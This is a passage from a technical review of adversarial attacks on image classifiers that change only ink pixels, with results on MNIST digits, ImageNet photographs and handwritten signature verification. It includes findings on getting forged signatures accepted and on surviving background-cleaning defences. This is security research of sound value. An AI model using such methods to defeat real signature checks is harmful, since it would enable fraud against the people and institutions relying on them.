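Here dim X is the number of values in the image, and dim V is the number that the attacker may change. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. When p is 2, q is also 2, and the formula reproduces the square-root law. For the infinity-norm, q and the exponent are both 1, so halving the number of permitted values has the same effect as halving the budget.

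If the margin is linear, an attacker with a budget of ε on the infinity-norm can lower it by ε times the sum of |w_i| over the permitted values. A random tenth of the values has on average a tenth of the full sum, so the attacker needs about ten times the budget to lower the margin by the same amount. If a budget of 2/255 achieves a given success rate when the attacker can change every value, the same rate requires about 20/255 with a tenth of the values and 200/255 with a hundredth.

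Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet, with accuracies of 99%, 92% and 73%. They drew a new random set of values for each image and ran 16 steps of PGD. They chose longer steps because they found that some common step lengths leave much of the budget unused. They tried 32 budgets and 32 numbers of dimensions on MNIST and CIFAR10, and eight of each on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The success curves for different numbers of dimensions are separate when plotted against ε alone but nearly coincide when plotted against the formula.

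They conclude that success drops significantly only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the dimensions. This figure depends on the budgets they tried, since nothing in the formula changes abruptly at 10%. If the budget is much larger than the unrestricted attack needs, losing control of half the values hardly lowers success, but if the budget is only just sufficient, the same loss already lowers success. Their count of successes also includes images that the network mislabelled without an attack, so the ImageNet curves start at about 27%.

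Attackers can succeed by changing far fewer than 10% of the coordinates if they are allowed a large enough change. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a black-box attack that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of about 150,000 in ImageNet photographs and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. For that fraction, about 1%, the square-root law predicts a change whose 2-norm is 9.5 times the minimum.

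The formula works less well for the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The smallest successful attack on a linear margin then puts the whole change into the value with the steepest derivative, so how much a restriction enlarges the change depends on the steepest derivative among the remaining values. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, Godfrey and colleagues' approximation implies that an attack limited to 150 random pixels out of 784 needs a change only about 1.2 times as large. The approximation brought their MNIST curves closer together when the attack could change very few dimensions, but it overcorrected for moderate numbers.

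The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues also suggest that the steepest values are not much steeper than many others. On ordinarily trained networks, attacks that capped the change to each value at 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of the original success under the same total budget. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. If spreading the change over so many more values barely reduces success, losing the single steepest value shouldn't matter much either.

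### A handwritten digit

Applying these laws to MNIST requires the share of pixels that contain ink. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) gives an average of 150 non-zero pixels out of 784, or 19%. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports an average sparsity of 0.813, with values for the ten digits between 0.751 and 0.9. Its formula divides the non-zero pixels by all pixels, but in its text, high sparsity means a large background. Only the second reading agrees with the count of 150. Under that reading, ink covers 18.7% of an average image, and between 10% and 25% depending on the digit.

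| Pixels that may change | Increase in the 2-norm | Increase in the largest change |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (digit with the most ink) | 2.0 times | 4 times |
| 19% (average digit) | 2.3 times | 5.2 times |
| 10% (digit with the least ink) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |

On two MNIST networks, DeepFool's changes averaged 11% and 20% of the image's 2-norm. Multiplying by 2.3 to account for leaving the background unchanged gives about 25% and 46%. When size is measured by the largest change to any pixel, a digit that needs a change of 0.05 on every pixel would need about 0.26 if only the ink could change.

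With f = x, the scale ε must be larger than under a mask because most inked pixels have a tolerance below 1. The average MNIST pixel value is 0.1307, which the PyTorch tutorial subtracts from each pixel. If the sizes of the derivatives were unrelated to the ink, ε would have to be about 7.7 (1/0.1307) times the unrestricted infinity-norm. The same digit would then need ε = 0.38, which lets each inked pixel change by up to 38% of its value.

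### Why strokes differ from random pixels

The ink pixels are not a random selection, so their share of the gradient can differ from their share of the image. Dohmatob and colleagues describe a subspace by its alignment with the gradient, α, which is the length of the part of the gradient inside the subspace divided by the gradient's full length. On a linear margin, restricting the attack to the subspace multiplies the 2-norm of the required change by exactly 1/α. A random subspace has α close to √(m/d), which gives the square-root law. If α is zero, no linear attack within the subspace can work, however large it is.

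For a digit with ink on 19% of its pixels, a random selection of the same number of pixels would keep about 19% of the squared gradient. If the ink pixels held half of it, the 2-norm would grow by a factor of only 1.4. If they held 5%, the factor would be 4.5. The earlier four-pixel example was unfavourable because the ink covered half the pixels but held only 23% of the squared gradient, so the factor was 2.1 instead of the 1.4 expected for a random half.

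Digit strokes run through the middle of the frame, where a network has learned the most, and some of the background carries no information. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 MNIST images. If these pixels contributed nothing to the gradient, the ink would make up 21% of the remaining pixels and the factor would fall slightly, from 2.3 to 2.2.

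But other blank pixels are among the most informative in the image. Ink on the left side of a 3 would close its loops and make it an 8, so a network that tells the two apart has to give weight to the blank pixels there. An attacker confined to the strokes cannot change those pixels. Which effect is stronger can vary with the digit, the rival label and the network. A white-box attacker can determine this from a single Jacobian by comparing the gradient on the ink with the gradient on the whole image.

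The shape of a permitted set doesn't always matter much. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for every 228 in the image. For a random subspace of that size, the law predicts that the change must be about 15 times larger than in an unrestricted attack. Adding a combination of faint copies of the words to a photograph changed its label, and they judged the result indistinguishable from the original. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that structured patterns can be nearly as useful to an attacker as random ones.

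Scanning the same digit at a higher resolution raises the number of inked pixels but leaves their share of the image, and so the factor of 2.3, roughly unchanged. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked a range of networks using the same pictures at several sizes. The distortion needed for a fixed success rate fell steadily as the resolution rose. The extra distortion needed to reach one chosen label was modest and also shrank. Their attacks could change the whole image, so the results only suggest that finer scans would make restricted attacks easier too. The results also do not show whether the cause is the geometry of images or the design of the networks.

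### Sizes measured in *Adversarial Ink*

Beerens and Higham measured each perturbation by dividing its 2-norm by that of the image. For the targeted tests, they took 100 MNIST images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 900 attacks per algorithm. Algorithm 2, which may change any pixel, needed the smallest perturbations. Of the two algorithms that leave the background unchanged, Algorithm 4 did better than Algorithm 3, which they describe as performing quite poorly. Algorithm 3 minimises the common scale ε, which doesn't necessarily keep the 2-norm small, and in their example the 2-norm didn't fall steadily from round to round.

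Comparing Algorithms 2 and 4 is most useful here, because both minimise the 2-norm by repeated linearisation and differ mainly in the mask. The masked attack was larger, as the principle requires. Beerens and Higham plot the proportion of attacks that needed at least a given perturbation size, but they report no average ratio to compare with the predicted 2.3.

Their unrestricted baseline was also stronger than the one Ozbulak and colleagues used. In the untargeted tests, they compared Algorithms 2 and 4 with DeepFool and the 2-norm version of PGD, after applying the same final line search to all the perturbations. Algorithm 2 did slightly better than both. They suggest this is because it chooses the best list of scores as part of the optimisation and recomputes the linear approximation many times. A poor method is therefore unlikely to explain why Algorithm 4's perturbations are larger.

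A repeat of the untargeted tests used three networks and 100 images. The main network uses tanh, a smooth activation function, in its hidden layer. Replacing it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so has a kink, left the accuracy at 97% and had little effect on either algorithm. On the third network, the convolutional one from the black-box tests, Algorithm 2 needed larger perturbations than on the other two. Algorithm 4 needed larger ones there only for the few images that were hardest to attack.

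Leaving the paper blank therefore increased the size of the required change less for the convolutional network than for the others. One possible reason is that a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, including untrained weights for the corners that an unrestricted attacker can exploit. A convolutional layer applies the same trained filters everywhere. Beerens and Higham did not test this explanation, and three small networks trained on one dataset can't establish a general rule.

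### Predicting the size with a condition number

Numerical analysts pair the backward error with a condition number, which measures how strongly an output can react to a small change in the input. The error in the output is at most about the condition number times the backward error. Beerens and Higham define one condition number for each kind of attack:

μ₂(x) = ‖A‖₂ ‖x‖₂ / ‖F(x)‖₂

μ∞(x) = ‖ |A| f ‖∞ / ‖F(x)‖∞

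The normwise condition number, μ₂, uses ‖A‖₂, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch any perturbation. If a perturbation has a relative 2-norm of ε, the relative change in the scores is at most about μ₂ε.

The componentwise condition number, μ∞, accounts for the tolerances. The matrix |A| is the Jacobian with each entry replaced by its absolute value, so each entry of |A|f is the most that one label's score could change, on the linear approximation, if every pixel moved by its full tolerance. μ∞ is the largest of these entries divided by the largest absolute score. Fixed pixels add nothing because their tolerance is zero.

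A high condition number should mean that a small attack is enough, so it should correlate negatively with attack size. Beerens and Higham checked this on 1,000 images.

| Condition number | Attack and measure of size | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| μ₂ | Algorithm 2, relative 2-norm | −0.52 |
| μ∞ | Algorithm 3, relative infinity-norm | −0.33 |
| μ∞ | Algorithm 4, relative 2-norm | −0.34 |

All three correlations have the expected sign but are weak. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relation would account for 27% of the variation in attack size for the unrestricted attack and about 11% for the others. Beerens and Higham mention the less accurate linear approximation as one explanation, and the definitions suggest several more.

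Neither condition number includes the margin, so they measure how fast the scores can change but not how far they must change. Two images with the same Jacobian and similar scores can have almost the same condition number, even if one has a margin ten times as large and needs an attack ten times the size. Adding 10 to all ten scores would change both condition numbers without changing any label or attack. The ratio of the margin to the length of its gradient avoids both problems. Dohmatob and colleagues use this ratio, together with the alignment α, in their lower bounds on how many images an attacker can mislead.

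μ∞ also does not fully match Algorithm 4. With f = x, μ∞ gives faint pixels less weight than dark ones, but Algorithm 4 uses f only as a mask and minimises the 2-norm. μ₂ would be a closer match if the columns of A for the fixed pixels were set to zero. For a single rival label, the attacker could instead compute a/‖w_S‖₂, the linear estimate of the attack's size.

### Shrinking the open region of a photograph

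In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) attacked InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, using 50 photographs from nine classes. They allowed changes only in a central region, which they shrank step by step. They tested three attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every permitted pixel value once, by the same amount; PGD; and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which balances the size of the perturbation against success.

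The paper describes the settings as 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the pixels, but its results suggest that these percentages refer to the side of the central square. FGSM changes every value it is allowed to change by the same amount, so its average change over the whole image should shrink in proportion to the area it can alter. The average fell by 43% at the 75% setting, 74% at the 50% setting and 94% at the 25% setting. Those falls match squares with 75%, 50% and 25% of the image's width, which cover about 56%, 25% and 6% of its area.

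| Stated share open | Area implied by the results | FGSM success | PGD success | Carlini and Wagner success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 75% | 56% | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 25% | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 25% | 6% | 22% | 36% | 72% |

The FGSM column is not comparable with the other two. Reddy and Gujral counted FGSM as successful if it cut the network's confidence in its original answer by at least half, even if the label stayed the same. PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack had to change the label within 250 iterations.

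The sample is also small, at 50 photographs. Each photograph counts for two percentage points, so the rise from 82% to 88% in the last column comes from three photographs. A smaller region cannot help the attacker, so this rise is not a real effect. The 36% for PGD has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The successful attacks took more iterations and made more extreme changes than unrestricted attacks. The table below gives the average number of iterations and the range of the perturbation (its highest value minus its lowest) as multiples of the figures for unrestricted attacks.

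| Stated share open | PGD iterations | PGD range | Carlini and Wagner iterations | Carlini and Wagner range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 23.6 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 2.1 |

The PGD range does not fit the stated settings. With steps of 0.01, the range is already 0.02 after one round, and the limit of 0.02 in each direction caps it at 0.04, so it could at most double. Because it grew to 3.9 times its size, either the limit was looser in practice or the program applied it differently.

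For random pixels, the infinity-norm law predicts changes about 16 times as large at 6% of the area, well above the increases in the table. The middle of a photograph usually contains the object, so its pixels probably affect the label more than average. The figures for the smallest region also include only the photographs on which the attack still worked, 18 out of 50 for PGD. PGD's first step moves every value by 0.01, so the unrestricted attack could not make a smaller change, even on photographs where one would have been enough.

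## What the change looks like and which wrong label it produces

An attack that leaves the background unchanged needs a larger change, but people may still find it harder to notice, because visibility depends on what surrounds the change. *GreedyFool* (2020) illustrates this with 3 by 3 blocks of pixels altered by the same amount in different parts of an image. The blocks are easy to see in smooth regions but hard to see in textured ones, an effect known as texture masking.

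Blank paper is smooth, so even a faint smear stands out on it. But the inside of a solid pen stroke is smooth too, so texture masking alone can't explain why altered ink would go unnoticed. The other reason is that readers expect ink to vary, because pens skip and blot, but seldom see grey patches on clean paper.

A very small change can also be obvious. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) shows an image of a 6 that people read as a 5 after a single pixel is changed, a difference of less than 1% in the 2-norm.

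### Smudged paper, grey strokes and uneven ink

Beerens and Higham took the first training image of each digit and used Algorithms 2, 3 and 4 to attack it towards each of the nine wrong labels. They printed the results as dark ink on white paper. Algorithm 2, which may change any pixel, leaves the paper looking dirty or smudged. Algorithm 3 keeps the paper clean but turns large areas of the strokes from black to grey, which Beerens and Higham call quite noticeable. Algorithm 4 also keeps the paper clean, and its strokes look as if the pen had delivered ink slightly unevenly.

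The grey areas come from the infinity-norm that Algorithm 3 minimises. With f = x, once one pixel has changed by the proportion ε, changing the others by the same proportion doesn't raise the norm, so every useful pixel moves to its limit. Where removing ink helps, all pixels at full ink fall to the same grey, 1 − ε. Many neighbouring pixels with gradients of the same sign then form a flat grey patch.

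Algorithm 4 minimises the 2-norm, which includes the change to every pixel, so it changes pixels less if they have little effect on the margin. For example, suppose a stroke has 100 pixels at full ink and the margin is 3. Removing ink lowers the margin at a rate of 1 for ten of the pixels and 0.1 for the other ninety.

| | Ten influential pixels | Other ninety pixels | 2-norm of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
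| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Algorithm 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.58 |
| Algorithm 4 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Algorithm 3 has a smaller maximum change than Algorithm 4 (0.16 compared with 0.28), but it fades the whole stroke. Algorithm 4 changes ninety pixels by at most about seven of the 255 grey levels and visibly changes only ten. Those ten would look like a weak spot in the ink if they were next to each other, or like speckle if they were scattered.

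### The nearest wrong label

The constraint also affects which mistake is easiest to cause. Beerens and Higham attacked 1,000 images towards every wrong label and recorded which label needed the smallest perturbation. The table shows the two most frequent results for each digit.

| Original digit | Any pixel may change (Algorithm 2) | Only ink may change (Algorithm 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (38%), 2 (16%) | 5 (49%), 6 (16%) |
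| 1 | 3 (42%), 7 (28%) | 2 and 8 (19% each) |
| 2 | 3 (57%), 8 (19%) | 3 (52%), 8 (13%) |
| 3 | 5 (57%), 2 (19%) | 5 (48%), 2 (14%) |
| 4 | 9 (64%), 7 (15%) | 9 (36%), 8 (25%) |
| 5 | 3 (53%), 7 and 8 (13% each) | 3 (40%), 8 (26%) |
| 6 | 5 (52%), 2 (22%) | 5 (39%), 4 (29%) |
| 7 | 2 (40%), 3 (31%) | 3 (38%), 9 (24%) |
| 8 | 3 (40%), 2 (31%) | 3 (28%), 5 (24%) |
| 9 | 7 (42%), 4 (23%) | 4 (63%), 7 (24%) |

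The most frequent wrong label is the same under unrestricted and ink-only attacks for every digit except 1, 7 and 9. If all digits were equally common and both algorithms attacked the same images, the full distributions imply that the nearest wrong label changed for at least 27% of the images. Someone who tests a digit reader only with unrestricted attacks would therefore misjudge which errors an ink-only attacker can cause most easily.

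These shifts appear to come from the mask rather than the choice of norm. Algorithms 3 and 4 minimise different quantities, but both leave the background unchanged and they give similar results. For a 9, the nearest label is 4 in 59% of cases under Algorithm 3 and 63% under Algorithm 4, compared with only 23% under each of the two unrestricted algorithms.

Beerens and Higham attribute the shifts to the removal of ink. Algorithm 2 can add strokes on blank paper, while Algorithm 4 can only alter existing ones. A 9 that loses the upper part of its loop can become a 4 with an open top, as some people write it. A 3 can lose ink to become a 7, and the share of 3s whose nearest label is 7 rises from 4% to 10%. No other digit looks like a 1 with some ink missing, which would explain why the results for 1 spread over many labels. The two most frequent labels for a 1 cover 70% of cases under Algorithm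 2, compared with 38% under Algorithm 4.

The data support this explanation better for some digits than for others. There are about 100 images of each digit. The change for 9 involves about 40 images, but the rise from 3 to 7 involves only about six and might not recur in another sample. The share of 8s whose nearest label is 5 rises from 9% to 24%, which also fits the explanation because removing two pieces of an 8 leaves a 5.

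Other entries show the opposite. An 8 without its left side is a 3, but the share of 8s nearest to 3 falls from 40% to 28%. Removing part of a 9's loop can turn it into a 7, but the share of 9s nearest to 7 falls from 42% to 24%. Averaged across the nine other digits, the share nearest to 7 falls from 16% to 12%. The average share nearest to 8, which usually requires adding strokes, rises from 9% to 13%. Among 4s, the share nearest to 8 rises from 10% to 25%.

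A classifier can label an image 8 even if it doesn't look like an 8, so the wrong label that is easiest to produce isn't necessarily the digit easiest to make by redrawing the original. Beerens and Higham could test their explanation directly by measuring how much ink each attack removes and how much it adds.

Other evidence suggests that attacks work partly through shapes people recognise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations of the same image over several networks and found features that people could easily identify. The part of the perturbation along the object's contour was significantly more effective at fooling models than the part in the background.

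A recognisable change can also reveal which wrong label the attacker wanted. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people tried to identify the wrong label a machine had given an altered image. They succeeded with handwritten digits in which as many as 14% of the pixels had changed. When the change was a visible patch in the corner of a photograph, 87% of participants did better than chance. Nobody has reported the same test for ink-only changes, which might give a much weaker hint.

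### Whether people find the result natural

Beerens and Higham argue that their altered digits look natural because real handwriting varies in similar ways. They point to line continuity, line quality and pen control, which forensic handwriting references list among 21 discriminating elements of handwriting. They support this with printed examples but do not test it on people.

The known variation in handwriting makes the altered digits plausible, but it doesn't show that viewers would accept them. The elements on the forensic list can also help reveal the alteration, because examiners use them to tell one person's writing from another's. A clerk might ignore an uneven stroke that an examiner would study closely. The altered ink also has to be uneven in the way real pen strokes are, and nothing in the attack's objective ensures that.

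Luo's user study of *ExploreADV*, the attack system with per-pixel limits, measured how easy the software was to use. Four volunteers followed instructions for about 15 minutes and then completed a standard 16-question questionnaire. On its scale of 1 to 7, where lower is better, the system scored 1.81 overall, compared with an average of 2.82 across 21 earlier studies of other products. The volunteers did not judge whether the changes to the images were visible. Luo relies on example images and automatic measures of similarity for that.

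Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, tested a localised attack with human participants. Their method calculates the local entropy around each pixel, which is high where many different grey values occur close together. In the study, they used a mask that allowed changes only where the entropy exceeded 4.2. They compared the masked attack, on 80 ImageNet photographs, with an otherwise similar one that could change the whole image. Both attacks had to make the network at least 99% certain of a chosen wrong label.

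Each of 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds per pair and decided whether the two were identical. Each pair contained the original image and either an identical copy, the result of the unrestricted attack, or the result of the masked attack. On average, participants called the masked pairs identical more than half the time and the unrestricted pairs identical less than half the time. The difference between the two attacks was very large, at 2.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

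This is good evidence that choosing where to put a change can make it harder to see, but it does not show that the masked changes were invisible. Göpfert and colleagues write that people did not perceive the masked images as different from the originals, but their statistical test found that participants called the masked pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical. The researchers also note faint artefacts around strong edges.

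The entropy rule is hard to apply to handwriting. A neighbourhood with only black and white pixels has an entropy of at most 1 bit, far below the threshold of 4.2, so the rule would forbid every change to a black-and-white scan. A lower threshold would allow changes at the edges of the strokes, including on some of the blank paper beside them.

Texture may also be a poor guide if viewers are looking closely at the textured part. *Rethinking Adversarial Examples for Location Privacy Protection* (2022) argues that people focus on the regions of interest in a photograph and can notice changes there, even when the altered image scores 99% on a similarity measure. It recommends altering smooth regions that attract less attention. People reading a cheque or a form look at the ink, which is where an ink-only attack makes its changes.

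Later studies offer better ways to test whether people notice that an image has been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recruited 330 people to judge 50 images each, one at a time, as altered or not. This is closer to a clerk's task than comparing pairs, because a clerk doesn't have the original. The study varied the size of the change, but an experiment on ink could vary where the change is made.

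In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each participant rated 50 untouched and 50 altered photographs, along with six items that checked whether they were paying attention. The untouched photographs are necessary for comparison because people doubt those too, giving them an average rating of only 0.92 in the first experiment.

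Fazlija and colleagues require evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by no more than 0.2. Failing to find a difference is not enough, since a small study could miss a real one. None of the six attacks they tested met this standard. Three changed colours and three used image-generating diffusion models, and none limited how much the pixels could change. The network under attack had also been trained to resist small changes, so the attacks needed to be stronger. The results therefore don't predict how an ink-only attack would fare, but they show that examples chosen by an attack's designers are weak evidence that it is imperceptible.

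### What image-quality measures miss

Without human ratings, researchers often use automatic measures. The simplest is the mean absolute change over all pixels. Another is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for which higher values mean a smaller change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(n / ‖Δx‖₂²),

where n is the number of pixels. For images of a given size, PSNR therefore contains the same information as the 2-norm. *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021) accordingly groups it with the norms as a poor match for human vision.

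The next table compares three changes to a 28 by 28 image, all with a 2-norm of 1.4.

| Change | Mean absolute change | Largest change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels by 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 26 dB |
| 150 inked pixels by 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.114 | 26 dB |
| Four pixels by 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.7 | 26 dB |

PSNR does not distinguish between a faint film over the whole page, slightly uneven ink and four glaring dots. The mean change is by far the smallest for the dots. Both measures improve when the image includes more unchanged paper. If the digit with four altered pixels were part of an A4 scan with 8.7 million pixels, the PSNR would rise from 26 to 66 dB, although the digit would look the same.

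The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images by their average brightness, their contrast and how closely their patterns match. For patches p and q,

SSIM = (2μ_p μ_q + C₁)(2σ_pq + C₂) / ((μ_p² + μ_q² + C₁)(σ_p² + σ_q² + C₂)).

Here μ is the average pixel value in a patch, σ² is its variance, and σ_pq is the covariance between the two patches. The constants C₁ and C₂ are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The score is 1 when the two patches are identical.

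*Latent Magic* (2023) explains that programs usually calculate SSIM in a window that slides across the image and then average the results. A small blot may barely lower this average. With 7 by 7 windows, a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 47,524 window positions, and a single pixel falls within at most 49 of them. Even if changing that pixel reduced the score to zero in all 49, the average would still be 0.999. Reporting the lowest window score as well would reveal the damage.

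SSIM also scores changes to blank paper inconsistently, because its brightness term depends on which shade the file stores as zero. Suppose an attack changes a blank patch evenly by 0.05, leaving a faint grey film. If blank paper is stored as 0, as in MNIST, the SSIM of the patch is 0.0001 / 0.0026, or 0.04. If it is stored as 1, the SSIM is 0.999. A viewer would see the same grey film in both files if they were displayed as dark ink on white paper.

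In Luo's comparison on MNIST, limits based on local variation raised the average SSIM on the fully connected network from 0.82 to 0.93, even though the average largest change rose from 0.06 to 0.34. The higher score fits the idea that a larger change can be less conspicuous, but it is partly due to SSIM heavily penalizing any change to a background of zeros. The averages with and without the limits also cover different sets of images, because the attack with limits often failed.

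*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared automatic scores with people's ratings of attacked images and found SSIM and similar measures to be a solid alternative to norms. Fazlija and colleagues, however, describe automatic measures as poor predictors of human perception. *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (2021) also warns against relying on a single measure.

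*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) uses structural similarity (SSIM) instead of a norm to limit attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In MNIST images, where background pixels are zero, this limit strongly discourages changes to the background even without a mask. If the images were inverted, it would do much less to prevent a uniform grey tint across the background.

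## Signatures, handwriting and printed text

Attacks that change only the ink suit scanned documents better than photographs. Paper is nearly uniform, so marks added to it tend to show, and the ink pixels are fairly easy to identify. Many document systems also clean a scan before classifying it. This erases faint changes to the paper but keeps changes to the ink, so an attacker who perturbs the whole page may lose most of the perturbation.

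A signature verification system compares a signature with known samples from the same person and accepts or rejects it. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) describes two goals for an attacker. A forger wants the system to accept a false signature, while a person who plans to deny having signed something wants it to reject a genuine one.

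### Rejecting genuine signatures and accepting forgeries

Hafemann and colleagues used four collections of signatures, each from 55 to 160 people. In their main system, a neural network called SigNet turns each image into a list of features. A separate classifier for each person then decides whether the features match that person's signature. None of the attacks restricted which pixels could change.

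The attacks targeted one genuine signature and two kinds of forgery for each person: a skilled forgery, which imitates the person's signature, and a random forgery, which is somebody else's own signature. The system had classified all of these images correctly before the attack. The table compares the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses derivatives, with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the system's decisions. The noise is the root mean square change per pixel in successful attacks, on a scale of 255 grey levels.

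| Attacker's goal | Carlini and Wagner success | Carlini and Wagner noise | Boundary Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected | 100% | 1.35 | 100% |
| Skilled forgery accepted | 99% | 3.19 | 3% |
| Random forgery accepted | 97% | 6.07 | 0% |

With derivatives, the attacker could nearly always get a genuine signature rejected or a forgery accepted, but the forgeries needed 2.4 to 4.5 times as much noise. Hafemann and colleagues could see some of this noise, especially on the forgeries. Without derivatives, the attacker could still get genuine signatures rejected at will but almost never got a forgery accepted.

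The gap probably arises because the system accepts only images that resemble one person's signature. Many different changes can make it reject a genuine signature, much as an untargeted attack can end at any wrong label. Getting a forgery accepted is closer to a targeted attack, because the changes have to make it resemble that person's signature to the system.

The attacker's knowledge also matters. In one test, the attacker trained a substitute network on signatures from other people and used it to prepare the images. The fast gradient method, which takes a single step along the gradient, still got 60% of genuine signatures rejected. No attack prepared this way got more than 2.3% of forgeries accepted. A success rate for an attack on signature verification therefore means little without knowing which of these two results the attacker wanted.

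### What background cleaning removes

Hafemann and colleagues' system inverts each scan so that paper is dark and ink is bright. It then uses Otsu's method to choose the grey level that best separates the dark pixels from the bright ones. Pixels below this threshold become zero, and the rest keep their shades of grey. In images cleaned this way, the tolerance vector f = x protects all of the background.

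To test the effect on attacks, they cleaned the images again after the attacker had altered them. The next table gives the attacks' success rates before and after this second cleaning. The fourth attack, simulated annealing, makes small random changes and usually keeps those that bring the image closer to the wrong decision.

| Attack | Genuine rejected, before | Genuine rejected, after | Skilled forgery accepted, before | Skilled forgery accepted, after |
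|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 100% | 89% | 41% | 31% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 18% | 100% | 12% |
| Simulated annealing | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Hafemann and colleagues suggest that the gradient-free attacks were weakened most because they make small changes to random pixels, whereas gradient-based attacks can make larger changes to fewer pixels. The total size of the perturbation probably matters too. The Carlini and Wagner attack is designed to only just cross the decision boundary, so removing part of the change usually restores the correct decision. The fast gradient method's changes to genuine signatures were about three times as large, so the part left on the ink was often enough to cause an error.

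Cleaning was much less effective when the network had been through adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples. After cleaning, the Carlini and Wagner attack still made this network reject 77% of genuine signatures and accept 77% of skilled forgeries. The attack needed more than twice as much noise against this network, so more of its changes may have exceeded the threshold.

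The attacks in these tests did not account for the second cleaning. Hafemann and colleagues warn that an informed attacker could, so they do not consider the cleaning a robust defence. An attack confined to the ink would pass through unchanged as long as the altered ink stayed above the threshold and the threshold stayed the same. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, an ink pixel lowered from 0.5 to 0.41 would survive cleaning, but one lowered to 0.39 would be set to zero, which might leave a visible gap in the stroke.

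### Attacks on the strokes of a signature

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Attack against Handwritten Signature Verification with Region-restricted Adversarial Perturbations*, confine all changes to the ink strokes, which are the support in the terms used here. Their method repeatedly updates the positions of the changes and adjusts their intensity, without using derivatives.

Li and colleagues' attack defeated a state-of-the-art verification method 92.1% of the time. They describe its changes as almost invisible and less marked than those of existing attacks. As expected of an attack that leaves the background unchanged, it also survived background cleaning, which they found could disable almost all existing attacks on signature verification. By contrast, the gradient-free attacks that Hafemann and colleagues tested against SigNet succeeded at most 2% of the time after cleaning.

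The comparison is limited because the two groups attacked different systems. The abstract also gives 92.1% as a single figure, without separating rejected genuine signatures from accepted forgeries. A rate that high would be far more surprising for forgeries. Li and colleagues call their attack the first black-box attack on signature verification, although Hafemann and colleagues had already tested methods that use only a system's outputs.

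Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) report results in *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method* that allow a direct comparison of attacks with and without a stroke mask. They attacked a different network, also called SigNet, that turns two signatures into lists of numbers and accepts them as a match if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. Their mask allowed changes only where the pixel value exceeded 155 out of 255, so presumably neither the paper nor the faintest ink could change. The table gives the share of genuine signatures that PGD caused the system to reject. CEDAR is one of the collections that Hafemann and colleagues used, and BHSig260-B contains Bengali signatures.

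| Collection | Limit on each pixel's change | Any pixel may change | Only strokes may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 0.05 | 0.07% | 100% |
| CEDAR | 0.3 | 45% | 100% |
| BHSig260-B | 0.05 | 68% | 73% |
| BHSig260-B | 0.3 | 100% | 20% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that restricting changes to the foreground can make this kind of attack more effective. The success rate rose in three of the four comparisons, but a mask cannot improve the best possible attack, so these rises must come from the way PGD searched. The search must also explain why the success rate on the Bengali signatures fell from 73% to 20% when the stroke-only attack had a higher limit.

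PGD got no forgeries accepted in any of the eight settings. Guo and colleagues' own attack did much better, with 99.7% of 1,380 forgeries accepted on CEDAR and 82.9% of 9,433 on BHSig260-B. It starts from a forged signature and changes the image to reduce a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the distance between the network's outputs for the forgery and a genuine signature, as long as that distance exceeds the threshold;
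- the total absolute change to the forgery;
- the difference in writing style, which the attack measures through correlations between features inside the network;
- the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

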